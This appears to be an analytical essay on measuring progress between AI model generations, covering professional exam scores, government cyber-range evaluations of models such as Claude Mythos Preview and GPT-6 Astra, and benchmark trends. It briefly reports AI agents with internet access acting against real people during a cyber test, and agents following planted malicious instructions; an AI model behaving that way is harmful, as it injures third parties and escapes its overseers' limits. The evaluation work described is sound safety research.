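To pass, a model needed 70% on Level I, 60% on Level II and an average of 63% across the two parts of Level III. It also needed a minimum score in each topic on the first two levels. GPT-3.5 failed all three levels. GPT-4 passed the first two and missed the third by one point, and every later model in the table passed all three.

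The newest models all score near the maximum on Level I, where GPT-5 got 18 questions wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 and Gemini 3.0 Pro 16. Level II doesn't distinguish them either. On Level III, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored higher than its predecessor on written answers but lower on multiple choice, by eight questions out of 132, which could be luck. The gain on written answers is larger, but an AI model, o4-mini, marked them, and Patel and colleagues warn that AI markers tend to favour longer answers.

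The prompt also changed the gap between versions. On Level II, GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by 39 points when the prompt asked only for the answer and by 23 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. The gap narrowed because GPT-4 needed that instruction, whereas GPT-5 reasons before answering without being told to. An answer-only prompt, even when given to both models, would therefore have overstated the progress for anyone who knew how to prompt GPT-4 well.

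Combining results from different studies is even riskier. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on Level III, with a different prompt, and reported an overall score of 69.2%. The model's scores on the two parts in Patel and colleagues' study average 84.6%. Both results are passes, but they differ by 15 points, more than the 11-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in Patel and colleagues' study.

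### Medical licensing and specialist exams

General medical exams stopped separating the best models earlier. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing medical AI*, gave three OpenAI models the same 1,188 text questions from Taiwan's licensing exam. GPT-3.5 scored 65.7%, GPT-4 95.7% and GPT-4o 96.7%, so GPT-4 left little room for improvement.

On MedQA, a widely used collection of American medical licensing questions, the best score rose from 60.2% in 2022 to 94.7% in *From Small to Large* (2026). Ten of the fourteen models in that study, including one with only 9 billion parameters, beat GPT-4's 2023 score of 86.1%. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (October 2026), Freyer, Glauert and colleagues recorded a best score of 96.86% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, which leaves 40 wrong answers. They also flagged 108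 questions that may refer to an image missing from the text, so some of the remaining errors may be due to flaws in the test.

Specialist exams left more room for improvement, at least for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology*, Takeshita, Kawazu and colleagues (2026) tested three GPT models on 149 questions from the written exams that Japanese specialists in dental imaging took in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They typed in each question in Japanese with no special prompt. The pass mark was 70%. GPT-3.5 scored 40.3% overall and failed all three years, GPT-4 scored 67.8% and passed only the 2021 exam, and GPT-5 scored 76.5% and passed all three. On the 2022 exam, GPT-5 got 36 of 50 questions right, one more than it needed to pass.

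GPT-5 answered 13 more questions correctly than GPT-4, and the whole gain came from questions that required two or three answers. On questions with a single answer, both models got 67 out of 81. An overall score would not have shown this difference. The pattern may mean that GPT-5 was better at following complicated instructions or weighing several options, rather than that it knew more about radiology.

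When no pass mark is available, researchers can compare models with trainees. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, neurology residents averaged 64.9% on 107 questions. GPT-3.5 scored 53.3%, GPT-4 68.2%, GPT-4o 81.3% and GPT-5 84.1%. GPT-4 was the first of these models to score above the residents' average, and GPT-5 answered only three more questions correctly than GPT-4o.

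### New papers every year

Old exam questions circulate, so a model may have been trained on them. The CFA questions were behind a paywall, but Patel and colleagues could not rule out that the models' training data included paraphrased versions. Exams with a new paper every year reduce this risk, because a model cannot have trained on questions published after its developer collected the data. Mathematics competitions are popular with testers partly for this reason.

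In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 medical licensing exams. The models' training data ended between September 2024 and March 2025, before the government published the 2025 questions and answers on 28 April 2025, and the researchers turned off web search. If the models had been relying on memorised answers, they should have done worse on the 2025 exam.

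| Model | 2019 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Grok-4 | 95.2% | 96.0% |

None of the differences between years is statistically significant, which is good evidence that memorised answers do not explain the high scores. It isn't quite conclusive, because the 2025 paper was easier, and this could hide a small advantage from having seen the 2019 one. At least 90% of medical students had answered correctly on 60% of the 2025 questions, compared with 51% of the 2019 questions. However, in Liu and colleagues' breakdown by difficulty, all four models did slightly better on the 2019 paper's moderate questions but slightly worse on its difficult ones, which doesn't suggest such an advantage.

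An exam paper is new only to models trained before it was published. If a tester gives the 2025 paper to GPT-5 and then to a successor trained in 2026, the successor may have seen the answers. If the successor gets the 2026 paper, a higher score may mean only that the paper was easier. The best solution is to give both models the newest paper, which is possible only while the older model is still available.

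If successive models take different exams, the tester has to adjust for difficulty. Exam boards do this by converting raw marks to scaled scores or by moving the pass mark. Testers can also grade the model alongside that year's students, as Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and colleagues at the University of Maryland do with their law school finals. GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned grades from B+ to D, while OpenAI's o3 got between A+ and B in spring 2025, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). A year later, GPT-5.5 got between A+ and B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026).

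The Maryland researchers conclude that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and may have done worse. They discount o3's two lowest grades, one because of a human error and the other because the Supreme Court had overturned an important precedent after o3's training ended. They suggest that AI's legal performance may be levelling off, but acknowledge that the result could be noise. Noise seems at least as likely, because GPT-5.5 received only eight grades. A grading curve also stops at A+, so it cannot show improvement beyond the best students.

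Curves and percentiles also depend on who takes the exam, and that group changes. The average score on the multiple-choice bar exam fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, according to the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE, 2026), so a model with the same scaled score would have ranked higher in 2026. Pass marks change too, and NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) lists Iowa's as 266 in February 2026 and 260 in July.

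Ten jurisdictions switched to a new version of the bar exam in July 2026, and NCBE expects 50 to have begun using it by July 2028. The new exam is scored from 500 to 750, and NCBE warns against comparing its scores with the old ones. As the old exam disappears, testers will have to give future models old papers to compare them directly with GPT-4, which scored 298.

### What a pass shows about doing the job

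A pass is good evidence that a model can recall a profession's standard knowledge and apply it to short, well-defined problems. This makes the model useful as a study aid. On one part of Japan's 2025 medical exam, the four models Liu and colleagues tested scored around 290 out of 300, while students averaged about 230, according to a preparation school.

A person's pass, though, is also evidence of things the exam doesn't test. A candidate for the American bar has usually spent seven years in higher education. A candidate for the Japanese radiology board is already a qualified specialist and must also pass a test of reading images, which the models did not take. Takeshita and colleagues therefore say that GPT-5's pass does not make it equivalent to a specialist, who also needs clinical judgement and practical experience.

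The bar exam is only a rough measure of legal skill, even for human lawyers. Martínez points out that it covers general principles instead of any particular state's law, and that practising law doesn't involve answering multiple-choice questions. Essays are closer to a lawyer's work, and they were GPT-4's weakest part. Compared with people who had passed the exam, GPT-4 scored at the 69th percentile on multiple choice but only the 15th on the written half.

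The remaining errors can matter more than the overall score. When Liu and colleagues reviewed the Japanese medical answers, they found that models had confused left and right on X-rays and chosen the wrong next step. Both mistakes could harm a patient, but an exam deducts only one or a few marks for each. On the CFA's Level II, Gemini 3.0 Pro made no errors in economics or quantitative methods but got 21% of the ethics questions wrong.

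Exam questions also supply all the relevant facts and have an agreed answer. Patients often have several illnesses and an incomplete medical history, so Liu and colleagues think licensing questions probably overestimate how well a model would do in a clinic. Progress on exams does not always carry over to other written tests. *From Small to Large* found that the best score on PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical research papers, was 81.6% in 2026, almost the same as GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023. Over the same period, the share of MedQA questions that the best models missed fell from about one in seven to about one in twenty.

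## Invited tests of a restricted model

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview when it announced it on 7 April 2026, so early independent evidence about the model came mainly from testers Anthropic had invited. The AI Security Institute concentrated on hacking, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict access.

### Separate tasks and simulated networks

AISI used two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a weakness in a practice system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the levels for a set of 70 tasks:

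| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Mythos Preview had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. The testing software showed the model whether it had succeeded but gave no hints about partial progress, according to AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

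The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Testers count the steps completed as well as the full attacks, so they can compare models that never finish.

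Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at this range with the full budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Each attempt at that budget cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. Some older models had only five attempts at the full budget, so their averages are less certain.

AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, but it was the harder of the two.

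### The April results

Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. That percentage is based on few tasks. If there were eight, as in the table, 73% would correspond to 29 successes in 40 attempts. The standard error would be about 7 percentage points if all 40 attempts were independent, and as much as 16 if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

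Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack in The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete attempts raised Mythos Preview's average a good deal, since the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

Ten attempts also leave the completion rate very uncertain. A model that finishes 3 times out of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, using a 95% interval. The result does show that the model could complete the attack, though one verified success would have been enough to show that.

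Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the part of the network used for ordinary office computing, before it reached the industrial equipment, so AISI drew no conclusion about how well the model could attack industrial systems.

### The retest in May

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI noted that later iterations of the same model can change estimates of what the best AI can do, even without a new release.

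The rise from 3 to 6 completions could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine completions about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes luck a less likely explanation. Assuming the first checkpoint also had ten attempts there, equally capable checkpoints would produce such a large difference across both ranges only about 3% of the time.

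Anthropic's partners received the newer checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI's April figures therefore probably understated the capabilities of the model the partners were using.

### Why the ranges showed more change

In April, AISI described its capture-the-flag results as continued improvement and its range results as significant improvement. One reason for the difference is that the capture-the-flag tasks were becoming too easy to show further gains. Only six tasks in the suite would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the small budget of 2.5 million tokens, so a stronger model could not have scored higher on them. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the token limit.

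A chain of steps also magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose each of the 32 steps has the same chance of success, p, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is then p³². A 30% completion rate requires p to be 96.3%, and a 60% rate requires 98.4%. Raising the success rate of each step by two percentage points would therefore double the number of completed attacks. Testers who gave models the steps one at a time would need more than 400 attempts with each checkpoint to detect that improvement reliably.

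Real attempts are more complicated, because steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again after a mistake. A long attack also requires the model to keep track of a plan and recover from dead ends, which a short task barely tests. When a model stalls, AISI cannot tell from the number of completed steps alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing. AISI also treats comparisons based on the ranges as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer ranges than separate tasks.

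Test results also depend on the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues analysed ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and found that newer models solved more tasks and were more consistent on those they could solve. Both gains were concentrated in the harder tasks, so including many easy tasks in an average dilutes them. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so a test with a smaller limit may miss much of what a newer model can do. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide range, rather than at one fixed limit.

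Their results also complicate the comparison between the two Mythos checkpoints. The first was still making progress on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, while the newer one had nearly levelled off by then, at a high but not perfect average. With a larger budget, the first might have closed some of the gap.

### METR's estimate

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026, before the announcement. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were 16 hours or longer, so METR declined to give a more precise figure.

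This estimate gives little indication of how much better Mythos Preview was than its predecessor, because the whole interval for Mythos Preview fits inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR thought its suite could still have identified a model far more capable than the best public ones, so the overlap is weak evidence against an enormous leap in software work generally. The overlap is compatible with a large improvement in hacking, which is only one part of the suite.

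A short testing period makes this kind of measurement harder. A full METR evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. Staff first use a smaller set of tasks to look for a scaffold that suits the model. Afterwards they check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. METR added the Mythos Preview result to its public page on 8 May, a month after Anthropic's announcement.

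### Comparison with GPT-5.5

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April 2026, but OpenAI made it generally available. It completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first Mythos checkpoint. AISI judged the two models similarly capable, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that people could already use the OpenAI model.

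CAISI tested both models for its July assessment. On CTF-Archive, its set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. The 4.9-point gap has a standard error of about 3.9, so GPT-5.5's lead could be due to chance. But the result makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview led by more than about three points on this type of task.

Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the points on ExploitBench, the test of building browser attacks from known flaws, while GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%. On the two software tests, Mythos Preview led by almost nine points on SWE-Bench Verified but by only two on PortBench, a difference well within the margin of error.

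CAISI ran these tests without system-level safeguards but left in the refusals that the developers had trained into the models. Its scores therefore do not show how much help an ordinary user could get from the public version of GPT-5.5.

The security firm XBOW, which also had access to Mythos Preview, had ten experts test it. They found that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when the models could also read the program's source code. The Decoder reports that the model's odds of finding a vulnerability were about 11 to 1, compared with roughly 7.5 to 1 for GPT-5.5. Those odds correspond to success rates of about 92% and 88%, which look much closer.

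XBOW also considered cost, which the government testers did not include in their scores. Given more time, GPT-5.5 often matched or beat Mythos Preview's results for less money. Mythos Preview was also weaker at tasks that required judgement. For example, XBOW rated it only "mediocre" at deciding whether commands were safe to run, because its answers could be technically right but wrong in practice.

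### Undefended targets

The main limitation of AISI's two ranges is that they have no security staff watching for intruders and lack many of the defensive tools that companies use. A model is also not penalized for setting off an alarm. In a real company, an alarm on the fifth step might lead someone to shut the attacker out before the remaining 27 steps.

AISI also gave Mythos Preview access to the network and explicitly told it to attack. AISI concluded that, under those conditions, the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* similarly argues that capture-the-flag tasks may be approaching saturation and that evaluations should include active defenders.

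Despite these limits, the ranges are still a fair way to compare the models with one another, because all the models attacked the same undefended network. But the comparison might differ on a defended network, where stealth matters. A model that completes more attacks by trying many things quickly could also set off more alarms.

### The sceptics and the reply

Some critics called Anthropic's restrictions overblown or a publicity exercise. Tom Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that AISI's April results fell short of the catastrophe Anthropic had initially implied. Quinn noted that the model failed 7 of its 10 attempts at The Last Ones and never completed Cooling Tower, which suggested it lacked some of the skills needed for complex attacks. According to an analysis Quinn cited from the technology site Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had extrapolated its claim of thousands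 of serious software flaws from fewer than 200 reports that people had checked.

This was a reasonable reading of the April results, but the May retest weakened it. The newer checkpoint completed both ranges, so the earlier failures were not signs of a lasting weakness. The point about well-defended networks still holds, because the retest used the same undefended ranges. The criticism of Anthropic's count does not affect AISI's results, since AISI ran its own tests.

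Epoch AI offers two explanations for why some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used an internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, whereas the version that partners received was much stronger. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also close to their ceilings.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into one index. It found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, and the index is not wholly independent evidence because some of the scores came from the developers. But CAISI's result on ExploitBench supports the same conclusion, that Mythos Preview was considerably better at turning known flaws into working attacks.

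Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of data-transfer software, tried the model on code that other AI tools had already searched. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do. But recognising a flaw that someone has already found may be easier than discovering it in a large program, so AISLE's result does not show that small models could have found them.

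### Later models and a harder range

Other models soon caught up on The Last Ones. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on it, ahead of Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

In August, AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had taken action against real people during a cyber test. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, after introducing tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring.

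*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a whole attack, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Anthropic had earlier published scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5 on the same benchmark. If Irregular had not changed the test since then, GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of both. On a separate set of tasks using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

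AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and, unlike its earlier ranges, no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for three successive OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The median times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

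| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model, according to Constantin. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had expected it to remain difficult for longer, but both Astra models solved it every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, at well under half the cost.

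The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is too large to be luck, although AISI thought Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol had been the best model in July on The Last Ones, a weakly defended network with a planted route, but doing well there did not guarantee success on a more secure network.

A configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords or other login details. This makes it harder to say whether they could have broken in from outside, but it matters less for comparing the three versions, provided that all of them benefited from the same error. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range had automated security controls but still no human defenders. When AISI published, it had no results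 from other developers' models on the range, so it could not say how Mythos Preview would have done.

Within about seven months of the April announcement, anyone with enough computing power could probably run a model roughly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a Chinese model, whose weights anyone has been able to download since November, with Mythos 5 on three new ranges that have better security than the early ones. The two models performed about equally well, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks.

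## Tests of public models and the trends drawn from them

Once a model is public, anyone can test it and its predecessors with the same questions, scaffold and token budget, and repeat the runs enough times that chance is unlikely to explain the results. Outsiders can also choose the tests, including ones the developer left out of its announcement.

Downloadable weights make the comparison even cleaner. CAISI runs Chinese models on its own cloud servers instead of sending questions to the developers' services, so the developers never receive the held-out test questions and cannot change a model partway through testing. However, a tester who sets up a model badly will underrate it. To guard against this, CAISI first reproduces some of the developer's published scores.

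### Four reports on Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI issued four such reports between September 2025 and July 2026. In the first, it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best Chinese one, DeepSeek V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

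In December, CAISI called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored 14 points higher on one hacking benchmark, the same on another, and about one point higher on SWE-Bench Verified. Reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in May and July 2026.

CAISI replaced much of its test suite between December and May as the old tests became too easy for models. Four benchmarks appear in both the 2025 and 2026 results. The table gives percentage scores, with GPT-5 for comparison.

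| Model | Year of test | SWE-Bench Verified | GPQA | SMT 2025 | OTIS-AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 25.4 | 72.6 | 75.0 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 2025 | 44.6 | 81.3 | 87.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 54.8 | 79.3 | 86.2 | 77.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2025 | 56.2 | 83.8 | 93.1 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 73.6 | 90.4 | 95.7 | 97.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 75.3 | 91.4 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
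| GPT-5 (American) | 2025 | 63.0 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 91.9 |

DeepSeek's score for fixing real software more than doubled from R1 to V3.1. Over the same three versions, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, rose only from 87.5% to 89.0%. By 2026, scores on the two mathematics tests (SMT and OTIS-AIME) were close to the maximum. CAISI's July mathematics scores also depended on a prompt that raised them by 5–10%, so if the 2025 runs didn't use it, part of the rise in the last two columns comes from prompting.

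The series also covers security, on which Z.ai published no results. In the September report, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In July, none of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2. But it resisted attacks less well than American models when CAISI used software to search for new ones tailored to each model.

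### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. The benchmarks in its technical report put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed itself to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 happened to do badly. These are the percentage scores:

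| Domain | Test | Questions public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Mostly withheld | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Software | PortBench | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Yes | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
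| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Yes | 96 | 94 | 99 |

Three tests account for nearly all of V4's deficit against Opus 4.6. V4 trailed by 14 to 17 points on ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles whose rule the model must infer), PortBench and CTF-Archive. DeepSeek's report included none of these three. On the other six tests, V4 scored within five points of Opus 4.6 in either direction.

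Contamination may be part of the explanation, because V4 did poorly on both tests with withheld questions. It can't be the whole explanation, because V4 also did poorly on CTF-Archive, which is public. Ceiling effects hide some of the difference on the mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, but not on FrontierScience, where V4 matched Opus 4.6 and both scored well below the maximum. The simplest interpretation is that V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at answering hard science and mathematics questions, but clearly worse at hacking, rewriting programs and solving unfamiliar puzzles. DeepSeek's benchmarks emphasised the areas where V4 was strong, while CAISI's also covered those where it was weak.

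A single rating for such an uneven model depends heavily on how the domains are weighted. In CAISI's formula, the ratings of two models that take the same tasks depend only on their weighted total scores. With a fifth of the weight on each domain, Opus 4.6 averages 70.7% in the table and V4 63.1%. Abstract reasoning, which consists of a single benchmark of puzzles, contributes 3.4 points of the 7.7-point gap. Without it, Opus's lead would shrink to 5.3 points. CAISI's conclusion that V4 trailed Opus 4.6 is therefore fairly safe, but that one benchmark accounts for much of the gap.

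The comparison with GPT-5 is harder to check because CAISI's May table does not include GPT-5. V4 scored higher on all four tests for which CAISI's tables give both models' scores, by 11 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by three to six points on the others. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two reports, and V4's developer had more time to train on public questions. But if the two models are level overall, GPT-5 must have scored considerably higher than V4 on tests for which the tables do not give its score.

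Another possible weakness is that CAISI runs every model in the same generic scaffold, which may lower the scores of a model that works best with its developer's own software. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token budget. These affect American models too, so they would change the gap only if they lowered V4's scores more than theirs.

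Readers may also question CAISI's motives, since it belongs to the government of one of the two competing countries. When it published the September report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was "clear that American AI dominates". However, CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models. In May it found that V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in September it had found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

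The best evidence that CAISI's assessment of V4 was roughly right comes from Epoch AI, which is outside government. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives V4 Pro 149.2 points, GPT-5 150.0, Opus 4.6 155.0 and GPT-5.4 156.5. The 90% interval for V4 Pro runs from 147.5 to 151.2, which includes GPT-5's score but excludes those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models that DeepSeek's benchmarks suggested were comparable to V4.

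### What "months behind" measures

A similar disagreement arose over GLM-5.2 in July. Z.ai described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in CAISI's tests it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% scored by even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

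Some of China's apparent progress, from eight months behind to six, may come from the change of tests. GLM-5.2's scores were hardly better than V4's. It led by about seven points on CTF-Archive and by no more than about two on the five other tests where it was ahead, and it trailed slightly on PortBench and PUMaC 2024. CAISI's July results also leave out ARC-AGI-2, the test on which V4 had fallen furthest behind.

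The lag also depends on whether the tester compares a model with one rival or with a trend. Epoch AI's trend line for the best models passed GLM-5.2's score of 152.0 in late September 2025, nearly nine months before GLM-5.2 came out. GPT-5.2, which CAISI used for comparison, was a little below the line when OpenAI released it, so measuring from its release date gives a shorter lag.

By the same method, V4 Pro was about nine months behind the trend. The margin of error on its own score gives a range of roughly 7½ to 11 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was only about five months behind, with a range of three to seven. In August, DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro with only a date added to the name. It scored 155.2, a gain of almost six points in under four months, and the frontier takes about five months to gain that much. The claim that Chinese models are eight months behind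 therefore describes particular models on particular tests, and a new release can make it obsolete within weeks.

### The index since 2023

A trend across many models can show more than a comparison of two successive ones. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models in turn set a new record on Epoch AI's index, each by about two points on average, which is less than the usual margin of error. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and the previous record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), too small a difference to be confident that Fable 5 was better. But the rise from 137 to 162 over the whole period is far too large to be noise.

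Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the models that set record scores. One covers reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024. The other line covers models without this ability, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year.

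Models also hold the top score for less time than they used to. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, according to another analysis by Epoch AI, and no later model has led for much more than three months. This is partly because more companies now release strong models more often, so shorter leads alone do not prove that progress is faster.

Epoch AI used its reasoning line, with data up to 1 September 2026, to forecast that a new record-setter on 12 November would score 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The interval is almost ten points wide, or about eight months of progress at the current rate, so one new model could score well above or below the line without showing that the pace had changed.

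### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

An apparent bend in a trend is hard to prove because a flexible enough curve can fit bends to noise in the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addressed this by judging each curve on how well it predicted results that weren't used to fit it.

The study used four measures of ability. Two were Epoch's own index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks by item response theory, and the fourth did the same for tasks from WeirdML, a programming benchmark. To each measure Epoch AI fitted eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line,

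y = a + bt

where y is ability, t is time in years, and a and b are constants that the fit determines. The fastest was a hyperbola,

y = a + b/(t₀ − t)

which shoots up to infinity on the date t₀. Between these came a straight line with one bend, a quadratic, an exponential and other accelerating curves, as well as a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

For its own index, Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions missed the actual scores over the following six months. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and measured again, repeating this until it reached the present. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error, a criterion that counts against curves that fit noise because they predict badly.

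Epoch AI chose the six-month window in advance. It repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, one of which filled in the days between records so that a cluster of releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI also left out one model or a block of days at a time to see whether the winner changed.

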